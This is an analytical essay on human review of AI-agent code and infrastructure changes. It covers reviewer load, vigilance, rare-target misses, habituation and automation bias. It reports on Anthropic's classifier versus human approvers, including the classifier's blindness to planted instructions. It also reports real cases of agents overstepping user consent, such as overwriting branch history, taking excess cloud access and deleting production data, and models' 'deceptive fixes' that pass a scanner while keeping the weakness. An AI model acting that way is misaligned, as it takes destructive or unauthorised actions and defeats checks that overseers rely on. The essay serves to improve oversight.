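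Most teams have a mixture of human and agent changes. If this team's volume grew as much as GitHub's did, it would open 56 changes a week, and at the May 2026 share agents would write about 13 of them. If the other 43 stayed at 71 lines each, reading all 56 at the slower pace would take about 23 hours, more than half of it spent on the 13 agent changes.

The calculation is rough and could err in either direction. It treats bots' changes, which are mostly very short, as if people had written them. It also uses medians, and a few enormous pull requests can raise the total far above what the median suggests. Nobody measured the Cisco reading speed on Terraform, which is mostly settings and has little of the branching logic that slows readers of ordinary code. Reviewers might read settings faster, or more slowly because they may have to check what AWS does with each one.

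### Why a merge rate does not measure scrutiny

Reviewers merged 87.4% of silent agents' pull requests and only 78.9% of people's, whereas one might expect them to merge fewer if they were struggling with longer changes. Much of the gap arises because silent agents work in repositories where maintainers also merge more of people's work (86.2%, against 75.6% elsewhere). Barrak and colleagues compared pull requests within the same repository, also allowing for size, tool and month, and found that silent agents' merge rate was 4.0 points below people's and disclosed agents' was 10.4 points below. A second analysis, which capped the most active repositories and compared changes of the same type, still found disclosed agents 8.4 points behind.

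Barrak and colleagues suggest that disclosed agents may have a lower merge rate because reviewers are suspicious of them, or because they work with less supervision from a developer and so produce work that deserves refusal more often. The merge rate alone cannot show which explanation is right. It also does not measure how carefully changes were reviewed. A change that a reviewer read line by line and sent back twice before approving it counts the same as one approved unread, and some repositories require no reviewer.

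A low merge rate isn't good evidence of careful reading either. Nobody recorded a reason for closing a little over half of the unmerged silent-agent pull requests and about three quarters of the disclosed-agent ones. Two of the researchers manually examined 60 refused agent pull requests from the kinds of change that maintainers merged less often. They found no stated reason for 27, and another pull request had replaced 12. Six were closed after objections to the approach or failing checks, and only four were closed by someone who explicitly objected to the work because an agent had produced it.

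Barrak and colleagues acknowledge that merging measures acceptance, not quality. Infrastructure changes are also merged before they are applied, so a merge rate is even weaker evidence of whether anyone examined the plan.

### What happened to review at one company

Records from inside a company come closer to measuring scrutiny. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a business software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, along with logs of AI tool use. By the end of that period, the company was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

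Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early 2025 level while human reviewers grew to 1.5 times theirs, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI review tools covered rose from about 19% to about 84%.

The researchers also separated commented reviews from silent approvals. The share of pull requests with a commented review fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share with only a silent approval stayed at about half. The median reviewer wrote about three commented reviews a month before and after, but roughly doubled their silent approvals. Reviewers seem to have done a fairly fixed amount of close reviewing and handled almost all the extra volume with silent approvals. Some silent approvals may follow a careful reading, since a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has little to write.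 But for that to explain the pattern, reviewers would have to have found far fewer things worth mentioning in a codebase that was changing about three times as fast.

The number of changes, rather than their size, thinned out review at the company. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which takes about 12 minutes to read at 300 lines an hour and is far below any of the Cisco limits. Splitting a 302-line agent change into five pieces would bring each piece within the limits, but the reviewer would still have 302 lines to read and five approvals to give, and repeated approval may itself wear down attention.

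The company's quality measures did not worsen. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that many defects and incidents do not lead to a reversal. The measure would be weaker still for infrastructure, because reversing a pull request does not restore deleted data.

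The company is also unusual in having unlimited budgets for AI tools and a public target, and He and colleagues regard its productivity gains as an upper limit on what to expect elsewhere. Its code is mostly Ruby, TypeScript, Python and Go. The researchers do not report infrastructure changes separately, so it is unclear whether its engineers kept reading Terraform changes while approving others without reading them closely.

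### Evidence that reviewers look harder at AI-written code

Other evidence suggests that people examine an agent's work more closely than a colleague's. Even at this company, when He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and allowed for size, the AI-labelled ones drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to decision. They were just as likely to get a human review. This is compatible with the company-wide decline in review, because the comparison is between pull requests facing the same queue.

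Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, reach a similar result from open-source work. They collected 278,790 conversations that reviewers started about particular blocks of code in 300 active GitHub projects between 2022 and November 2025. When a person began the review, conversations about human-written code averaged 1.76 comments, and those about agent-written code averaged 11.8% more, or about one extra comment in every five conversations.

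That figure rests on only 6,519 conversations, the 2.3% in which a person reviewed an agent's code. Zhong and colleagues identified agents by the account that opened the pull request, so they counted agents' work as human when it came from a person's account. Most important, the data leave out pull requests that reviewers approved without comment, so the average could rise even while most agent changes went through unread.

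More comments may not mean more scrutiny either. In two thirds of the conversations about agents' code, the agent replied and the conversation continued. In one example from Zhong and colleagues, the agent offered to move some changes to a separate pull request, and the reviewer learned only by asking that it couldn't create one. The reviewer's first comment led directly to a related change in 47.6% of conversations about human-written code, but only 17.5% of those about agents' code. Reviewers asked about the purpose or context of a change in 31% of their opening comments on human-written code and 17% of those on agents' code. Those questions are the most likely to reveal that an agent has picked the wrong account or invented a retention period, the faults that Scalr wants an approver to catch.

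For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed more than 20 pull requests that they regarded as largely AI-written. Of respondents, 77.8% reported having more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. When asked what makes them postpone or skip an AI-written pull request, 51.0% chose very large size without a clear division into parts, and 64.9% chose vague descriptions that looked machine-made. One respondent no longer reads broad generated refactors in one pass and asks for smaller stages.

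The survey also asked how likely respondents were to accept a change without further explanation once the automated tests had passed. For a refactor that claimed to leave behaviour unchanged, 52.3% were likely to accept it from a person and 19.7% from an AI tool, the largest gap among eight kinds of change. A Terraform rename is this kind of change, and without a `moved` block it can destroy a database. Respondents who act on their stated caution would ask about it. Rahman and colleagues treat the gap as an upper limit, because the question about AI-written changes always came second and explicitly mentioned human explanation.

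People who say they examine AI-written code more strictly may not do so at the end of a long queue. Those who answered the survey may also care more about the subject than those who ignored it. The researchers collected about 3,900 email addresses and also advertised on LinkedIn. Even if all 261 initial responses had come by email, the response rate would have been below 7%. The survey is good evidence that reviewers feel the load and have rules for managing it, but weaker evidence of how much they read.

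### Why a plan may be easier or harder to read than code

All these figures are for reading code, but someone who approves a change between plan and apply reads the plan. Its length depends on how many resources the change affects, so it can have little to do with the length of the diff. If an agent adds a cost-tracking label in a module that 60 servers share, the diff is one line long but the plan has 60 entries. If each entry is nine lines long, the plan is 540 lines and would take nearly two hours to read at the Cisco pace.

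A sensible approver would not spend two hours on the plan, because its entries are nearly identical. They can read one closely and skim the rest for anything that looks different. Skimming is efficient if the plan only changes labels. But if the forty-first entry replaces the `orders` database, the approver has to spot one odd entry among many similar ones, and the evidence on file position gives some reason to worry about entries that come late.

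For deletions, a long Terraform plan may be easier to check than code of the same length. A code reviewer doesn't know how many faults a diff contains, if any. A Terraform plan ends with a count of the changes, so an approver who sees "1 to destroy" after 60 label changes knows there is one entry to find. The approver can then search the text for "destroy" or "forces replacement" and skip the labels.

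The count of deletions helps less when a plan includes routine replacements. If the agent had also moved the 60 servers to a newer machine image, which AWS cannot change on a running server, the plan would destroy 61 resources, 60 of them intentionally. A search for "destroy" would return all 61, so the approver would have to think of searching for databases or read the type of each resource. Harmful in-place changes can also be hard to spot among the label changes.

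When a large agent change only creates new resources, Terraform lists the settings of each one, so 302 lines of new files can turn into a much longer plan made up entirely of additions. That plan would be tedious to read but would delete nothing. A limit on diff size would hold up this change and let the one-line encryption fix through.

Barrak and colleagues counted lines in diffs, and Cisco's analysts timed people reading source code, so neither study measured the length of a typical plan or the time an approver spends on one. Researchers could adapt the file-order experiment to plans by putting the same database replacement at the start of a plan for some approvers and at the end for others, varying the number of harmless entries around it, and counting how many people refused to apply the plan.

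## What repeated approvals do to attention

Splitting a large change into small ones gives reviewers more changes to approve or reject, and Anthropic and AWS would expect this to make them less careful. Psychologists have studied versions of this problem since the 1940s, and in 2026 Anthropic published evidence on people who approve an agent's commands.

### Detection falls during long monitoring

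During the Second World War, British airmen on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips from German submarines. They were trained and had every reason to care, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the simple test that the psychologist Norman Mackworth based on their job. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white surface one step every second, and participants had to report when it skipped a step. It did so 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once every 100 movements. Some participants watched for one hour, others for two, and others for two half-hours separated by a half-hour break.

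Participants missed more skips after the first 30 minutes and did not improve for the rest of the session. Shalev calls the decline drastic. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter written with tank crews in mind, reports a decline of about 10% after half an hour and a slower decline after that. Participants who took the break recovered completely. Mackworth also tried to improve attention during the two-hour session. Telling participants to expect more signals in an upcoming danger zone had no effect, but their performance improved sharply after a telephone message urged them to try harder.

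Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement, and many later experiments have reproduced it. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, at least half of the loss usually occurs within the first 15 minutes. In many of these experiments, people could still tell signals from non-signals as well as before, but they wanted more evidence before reporting a signal, perhaps because they had learned that signals were rare.

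An engineer answering permission prompts has a different task from Mackworth's participants. The pointer's skip was over within a second, but a prompt stays on the screen until someone answers it. Engineers also have more to think about. The same chapter describes a series of experiments in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout. The vigilance decrement is therefore a better reason to take breaks during a long session of approvals than to doubt someone who reads two Terraform plans a week.

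### People miss rare targets more often than common ones

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, found that people search much less accurately when a target seldom appears. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. It persists even when people can look for as long as they like, which makes it more relevant to approvals.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested whether the rarity of a target affects experts doing their real jobs. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, one by one to the normal screening work of 14 radiologists at a large hospital. Spreading them out kept cancers rare, at about 1% of cases. Nine months after the last of these, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single session of about three hours, where cancers made up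 half the cases.

The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers in their normal work and 12% of the same cancers in the session. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six readers and each of the other eight by at least one. The images had not changed, so most of these cancers were visible to an expert who expected to find some.

The two settings differed in how common cancer was, and also in whether the radiologists knew they were taking part in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that this knowledge should have worked against their result, since people would try harder for patients they believed to be real. However, the numbers are small, and a different radiologist might have caught a cancer that the one on duty missed.

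Signal detection theory, which researchers use to analyse such results, separates two reasons for missing a target. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell targets from everything else. The criterion is how much evidence the person needs before reporting one. Researchers calculate both from the hit rate H (the share of targets reported) and the false-alarm rate F (the share of harmless cases reported as targets):

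- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, and a higher c means greater reluctance to report. The radiologists wrongly reported 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the session. These rates give a c of about 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the session, so the radiologists were more reluctant to report when cancers were rare. Sensitivity was also lower in the clinic, about 1.4 compared with 1.8 in the session, which might be due to chance or to other differences between the settings.

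Across the research as a whole, reluctance to report rare targets explains the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion, which measures that reluctance, rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift. Sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not change reliably. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. The average may be too high, because smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, which can happen when weak results go unpublished.

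Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift in experiments that told people after every case whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. An engineer who approves a command and sees it run without trouble gets similar feedback. If the effect carries over, months of uneventful approvals would make the engineer slower to object, even if they could still recognise a bad plan when they looked for one.

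The rarity of each kind of target may matter too. In a game where players searched for 78 illegal items, they spotted items that appeared more than 1% of the time in 92% of cases, but spotted the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time in only 27% of cases, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Similarly, an approver who sees server replacements every week might notice them reliably but overlook the one database replacement of the year.

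### People stop reading warnings they have seen before

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something that is repeated. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a research review, cites a study in which the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 after three exposures. Spending less time is reasonable if the message is always the same, but it becomes a problem when a familiar-looking message contains something new.

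*Harder to Ignore?*, by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, builds on an experiment designed to study that problem. The researchers had participants respond to the same pop-up dialog repeatedly, then changed the text in one of its fields and measured whether people noticed. Anthropic later used a similar method with permission prompts.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning out security warnings*, ran a three-week experiment on students' own phones. Each weekday, the students downloaded and ranked apps from a store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to refuse any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos, and had checked with a quiz that they knew the list.

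The students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, but they followed the rule much less often as the weeks went by. A second group received warnings whose appearance kept changing. Their compliance fell much more slowly, and most of them were still following the rule at the end.

This result weakens the defence of universal approval that says a few approvals a day are too few to dull anyone's attention. It is not decisive, because students ranking apps for course credit have less at stake than an engineer with a production database. But the students knew exactly what to refuse, which an approver reading a Terraform plan often doesn't.

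### What Claude Code users approve

Claude Code originally asked by default for approval of every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and in August it reported 97%. Anthropic does not say whether it measured both figures the same way, so the increase does not show that users became less careful.

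Anthropic cites the 97% approval rate as evidence that users approve commands reflexively, although it grants that most of the commands are probably safe. The rate alone doesn't show whether the approvals were reflexive. If one command in 100 were dangerous, a reviewer who refused every dangerous command and no others would approve 99%, which is more than the users did. Users may also refuse a harmless command to have the agent try something else, so the 3% refusal rate doesn't measure how often they spotted danger.

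Approval prompts also cover only part of what the agent does. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule letting certain shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched the checks off or told the program not to ask again about shell commands.

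Users behave differently when the agent proposes a plan, and reject 39% of plans. Here, a plan is the agent's written proposal for how to carry out a task, such as which files it will change and in what order, rather than a Terraform plan. The agent shows it to the user before starting work. Users may reject a plan without finding a fault in it, because they prefer another approach or have remembered a requirement they left out of their instructions.

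The 39% shows that the same people who accept nearly every command will refuse something when they have an opinion about it. When users review a work plan, they judge whether the agent has understood the task, which they know better than anyone. Many shell commands are steps the user has never thought about. A Terraform plan could be like either, depending on whether the approver knows the infrastructure and what the change was for.

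### Anthropic's test of people against a classifier

To find out whether people stop dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Anthropic describes them as professional testers in its article and as developers in a chart caption, but gives no details of their experience. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

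Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage. Anthropic then ran the same commands through its auto-mode classifier.

Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that it allowed. The other two numbers in this table follow by subtraction:

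| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If every command had needed to pass both the classifier and the tester, the two together would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%) and let 110 through, so the testers would have added little to the classifier. They might have added even less if they had known about the classifier, because of automation bias.

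Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This drop fits both vigilance research and habituation. However, each tester saw only one swapped prompt, so the comparison is between different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through quickly from the start, and Anthropic does not say how it chose the moment for each swap.

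Repetition during the session also can't explain most of the failures, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. If they had kept refusing at the early rate, they would have refused about 179 commands instead of 143. The other failures may have happened because testers already had a habit of approving, didn't recognise the danger, or saw no reason to worry about an environment that wasn't theirs.

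The test could overstate how often people miss dangerous commands, since engineers protecting their own company's data have more reason to read the prompts. It could also understate it, because the commands were clearly dangerous, unlike a one-line encryption fix, and one dangerous command in a session of 50 prompts is probably more than most users see. If real dangers are rarer, the low-prevalence effect suggests people would miss more of them.

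Anthropic was testing its own product, and it does not say who wrote the dangerous commands or how. If they came from the categories its classifier is built to block, the 89% figure would overstate how well it blocks other dangerous commands. Anthropic also does not report how many safe commands the classifier would have blocked in this test, which matters because a program that blocked everything would score 100%.

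The March article gives such a rate for an earlier version of the classifier. That version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic employees' work. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic collected these cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the classifier may have let through some actions that a person had stopped.

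Anthropic examined these misses and found that the classifier had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who wrote "Clean up the PR" had not authorised the agent to overwrite the branch's history. Similarly, an engineer who tells an agent to apply the encryption fix has not agreed to lose the `orders` database.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Some of the harmful commands may have run without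 a prompt because the user had a rule allowing them.

Claude Code has since moved further from manual approval. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions in the terminal or VS Code start in auto mode on every subscription plan from version 2.1.283 onward.

### Ten dangerous commands in a thousand

Suppose an organisation's engineers answer 1,000 approval requests, of which 10 are dangerous. The figure of 10 is only an assumption, since Anthropic doesn't report how common dangerous commands are. With the detection rates above, the results would be:

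| Who decides | Detection rate | Dangerous commands stopped | Dangerous commands let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers, whole study | 13.6% | 1.4 | 8.6 |
| Testers early in a session | 17% | 1.7 | 8.3 |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Classifier, August test | 89% | 8.9 | 1.1 |
| Classifier, 52 real cases from March | 83% | 8.3 | 1.7 |

At the March rate of 0.4%, the classifier would also block about 4 of the 990 safe requests, which does little harm if the agent can find another way to do the work. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different tests and versions.

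If 1 in 1,000 of the organisation's requests were dangerous, each number in the last two columns would be a tenth as large. The comparison between people and the classifier would stay the same, except that people might do worse, for the reasons Evans and colleagues give.

Even the classifier leaves a substantial risk if a single missed command can cause the damage. If it has an 89% chance of stopping each of the 10 commands, independently of the others, the chance that it stops all of them is about 31%. This hardly matters when the loss is a scratch file, but if it could be a database without a snapshot, a team would want a protection that doesn't rely on anyone's attention, such as the plan-only credentials that Scalr recommends for agents.

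### From single commands to Terraform plans

The classifier's advantage may not extend to infrastructure plans. In the March design, it reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the results of those actions. Anthropic withholds the results because they may contain planted instructions. So the classifier would see `terraform apply` and the edit that added `storage_encrypted = true`, but not the plan's warning that the database "must be replaced". Its default rules cover production deploys, so it might block the apply anyway, but it would have to infer from the edit that the database would be deleted.

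The classifier does better when the danger is in the command itself. At Anthropic, a user asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account. The classifier detected the mismatch. By August, Anthropic was also giving the classifier the state of a repository before commands that can discard uncommitted work. A Terraform plan's list of deletions could serve the same purpose.

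A human approver at the plan stage sees the deletion, but laboratory research gives reason to doubt that they will act on it. Holding up a plan stops a colleague's work over a concern that usually proves unfounded, and people who expect to find no problem become reluctant to object.

This supports asking people to review fewer changes. If 10 plans in a queue of 1,000 are harmful, reviewers see one harmful plan in every 100. If rules automatically approve 900 of the harmless plans, one in 10 of the remaining plans is harmful. Caruso and colleagues found that people's threshold for reporting a target shifts in proportion to how common targets are, so reviewers should become more willing to object. But the gain may be modest. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of targets when targets appear in a tenth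 of cases or fewer.

The same article describes seven methods Wolfe and colleagues tried to counter the effect. Having two people search together did not help, and neither did forcing people to respond more slowly. This is discouraging for teams considering a second approver or a waiting period, though two engineers who know different things about a system may catch more than two people looking at the same picture. The only method that worked was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people learned after each case whether they were right, but it also produced more false alarms.

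Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could plant known cases in radiologists' normal work as a routine quality check. An infrastructure team could do the same by occasionally adding a harmful plan to its approvers' queue, with the platform set to block the apply whatever they decide. After a few months the team would know what share of harmful plans its own approvers stop, which Anthropic's test of single commands doesn't measure.

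## What reviewers do once the automated checks pass

By the time a person opens an agent's pull request, programs have usually checked its formatting, syntax and security, and the page shows that the checks passed. HashiCorp and Scalr disagree with Monperrus about whether seeing these results helps approvers judge the change or leads them to think they don't need to.

Psychologists began studying a similar problem when computers took over much of the work in airliner cockpits. People sometimes rely on an automated aid instead of checking for themselves, which researchers call automation bias. This causes omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not detect it. It also causes commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it.

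Both kinds of error are possible with the encryption fix for the `orders` database. An engineer who adds the line because the scanner's rule requires it, without finding out what it does to an existing database, makes a commission error. Approving the change because the scan now passes is an omission error by the reviewer. The scan in this example is correct, so neither error depends on a false result, such as a merge script recording a failed check as passed.

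### Errors in a simulated cockpit

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 undergraduates who each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a circle on a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red zone. Half also had a monitoring aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, and that the other instruments were always right.

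The aid gave no notice of 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On another six events, the aid gave an instruction that conflicted with the instrument readings, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times. Only one student never made this error, while 23.1% made it all six times.

These students estimated that the aid was about 82% reliable, when it was right 94% of the time on each measure. People can evidently doubt an aid and still rely on it, so reminding approvers that scanners are imperfect may not change much.

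The aid still helped overall:

| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events on which the aid was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Skitka reports the first and last rows, and the middle row follows by subtraction. Students without the aid did better on the 12 events than on the 88, probably in part because Skitka accepted any response to the silent events, even a wrong one.

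The aid added about 11 correct responses on the routine events and lost about 6 on the other 12. If a failure on one of those 12 had been twice as serious as a routine failure, the students would have been better off without the aid. That ratio is specific to this simulation, but infrastructure faults differ in severity by far more than a factor of two. A formatting fault can be fixed with a follow-up commit, while replacing a database without a snapshot destroys its data. A team that adds checks could therefore catch more faults on average and still do worse on the few that matter most.

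Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented the experiment to the aviation industry as a warning about cockpit design. The experiment applies less directly to Terraform approvals. The students had ten seconds to notice a gauge before it returned to normal, and they had to attend constantly to a joystick, while a Terraform plan stays on the screen until someone decides. Time pressure may explain some of the omissions, but it is less likely to explain why students followed an instruction that the gauge in front of them contradicted.

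### A second crew member, training and accountability

Many repositories require two approvals so that one reviewer can catch the other's mistakes, which is also part of the reason airliners have two pilots. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that an automated aid had not announced, and as likely to follow its wrong instructions. A second person did not help in Wolfe's visual search experiments either.

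The researchers also taught some participants about automation bias, which reduced commission errors but not omission errors. One plausible reason is that trained people can question a wrong instruction but have nothing to question when no instruction appears. If the same holds for infrastructure, a team could teach engineers to question a scanner's recommended fix, but teaching them to notice what the scanner never examined would be harder.

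Organisations also hope that people will take more care when they have to answer for the result. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested this on pilots who fly with computerised displays. Making pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not they had been made accountable, were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. Mosier and colleagues found this difference only in a post hoc analysis, and it may mean that careful people both feel responsible and check more.

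When the pilots explained their decisions, they also tended to "remember" cues that had not appeared. An engineer who says after an outage that the plan looked fine may likewise sincerely misremember what was on the screen.

Accountability had more effect in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, an experiment in which 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an automated aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students the researchers held accountable. Accountability may help when an aid fails often enough for people to notice. Approvers have less reason to check the results of a security scanner that is nearly always accurate, even if they are accountable for the decision.

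### Developers who started from an automated review

The closest experiment on code itself is in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024). In it, 29 developers reviewed six small programs, such as a stopwatch and a to-do list, in Java or Python versions of 75 to 528 lines. The developers had an average of 11.4 years of programming experience, and all but one were working as professional developers at the time.

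The researchers planted 48 issues across the 12 versions. Most made the code harder to maintain and some were logic errors, in roughly the proportion that earlier research had found in real reviews. They left out obvious faults such as crashes, which a developer would normally catch before asking for a review.

Each developer was assigned three programs, each under a different condition. In one, they worked without help. In another, they started from a review written by ChatGPT using GPT-4, and could keep, change or delete its comments. In the last, they started from a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers had written this review and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but told the developers that a program had generated it. Not everyone finished, so the analysis uses 72 reviews, 24 for each condition.

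| | No automated review | Started from GPT-4's review | Started from the complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | usually 100% |
| Issues of any kind reported (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on, all 24 reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time taken (median) | 37 minutes | 42 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Confidence in own review, out of 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

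Developers kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 had raised. GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average, and the developers' final reviews contained a median of 50%, so developers had added hardly any of the issues GPT-4 had missed. For example, GPT-4 missed a hexadecimal conversion that used base 8 instead of base 16.

If the developers had searched as thoroughly as those without help, and the issues GPT-4 missed had been no harder to find than the others, they would have found about half of the remaining 58%, for a total of about 71%. The gap between 71% and 50% roughly indicates how much less they searched because of the automated review.

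The extra issues that reviewers gained from GPT-4's review were mostly minor. Two developers from outside the study rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, the extra ones that unaided reviewers found averaged 1.8, and GPT-4's extra ones averaged 1.6. Reviewers who started from an automated review also tended to comment on the lines it had picked out, so their reviews of the same program were more alike. This weakens the case for requiring several approvers if they all read the same automated review first.

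The automated reviews did not save time, and even the complete review took time to read and verify. Given the number of reviews, the apparent increases in time and confidence are too small to distinguish from chance.

The sample is also too small to settle whether starting from GPT-4's review helps reviewers find planted issues. Tufano and colleagues estimate that it made almost no difference to the odds of finding one, but the margin of error runs from roughly half the odds to roughly double. They acknowledge this and ask other researchers to repeat the experiment. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) still lists the same pattern among the effects of AI assistance: reviewers find more issues that are minor, but not more that are severe.

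GPT-4 is also an old model, released in March 2023, and a current one would presumably find more than 42% of the planted issues. Developers kept almost everything in the complete review, which suggests that their results would improve with the model's. But if they still added little of their own, most of the issues the model missed would get through review.

Tufano and colleagues recommend showing reviewers the automated review only after they have submitted their own comments. An infrastructure team could similarly hide the scan results until the approver has written down what the plan will destroy. A failed scan could still block the merge.

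A review full of comments differs from a row of passes, however, because comments direct the reviewer to particular lines, while a pass means only that a program found nothing. One of GPT-4's 12 reviews listed no issues, which is close to a pass, but the 24 human reviews were spread over the 12 versions, so too few people can have seen it to show an effect.

Jetzen, Devroey and colleagues (2024), in *Towards debiasing code review support*, assume that reviewers under time pressure look for reasons to approve code instead of judging it objectively. They designed tools to counter this, such as a form that prompts the reviewer to think of several solutions. They tested how easy the tools were to use with only eight people and left the psychological effect for later work.

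None of these studies isolates how a passing check affects approvers. To measure that, researchers would have to show all the approvers the same Terraform plan, tell half that the security scan had passed and the other half that nobody had run one, and compare how many in each group objected.

### What a passing scan can hide in Terraform

*TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) tested three language models on fixing security findings in Terraform files and examined what the fixes did. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all since superseded. Each produced 96 repairs, 28 for files with a single planted defect and 68 for files from public GitHub projects. The prompt gave the model the whole file and the text of one finding from Checkov, a security scanner, and asked for a minimal patch that left everything else alone.

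Gemini's repairs removed the finding in 80 of 96 cases (83.3%), but only 10 of the repaired files (10.4%) passed a full scan with every Checkov rule. The lower pass rate is weak evidence of poor repairs, because the model had been told not to touch unrelated problems, and real projects often have several. In a separate test, 87 files passed Terraform's own validation. Terraform could produce a plan for only 38, but many of the failures came from components that the test environment could not load.

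The researchers could compare the plan before and after for 37 of Gemini's repairs, and annotators judged whether each repair met the purpose of the security rule. All 23 repairs of planted defects did. Of the 14 repairs to files from real projects, three did, one left the finding in place, and ten were what Alsaid and colleagues call deceptive fixes, in which the finding disappears but the weakness remains. The term does not imply anything about the model's motives.

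Nine of the ten concerned the same weakness. An AWS access policy lists permitted actions and the resources they apply to, and an asterisk in the resource field allows the actions on every resource. The scanner's rule looks for the asterisk in a particular place. Gemini rearranged the policy to put the asterisk somewhere else, and the scan passed, but the policy granted as much access as before. A reviewer who saw the finding disappear would have had some reason to think access was now narrower.

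Nine of GPT-4o's 14 comparable repairs to real files were deceptive, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced eight deceptive fixes. Alsaid and colleagues emphasise Gemini's rate of 71.4%, but it depends heavily on which repairs they could examine. When they added the components that the test environment lacked, another 31 of Gemini's repairs to real files became comparable. Annotators judged 28 of these to be sound, three left the finding in place, and none was deceptive. Across all 45 repairs, the rate is 22%. Nearly all the cases involve one rule, so it is also unclear how often other rules have the same gap.

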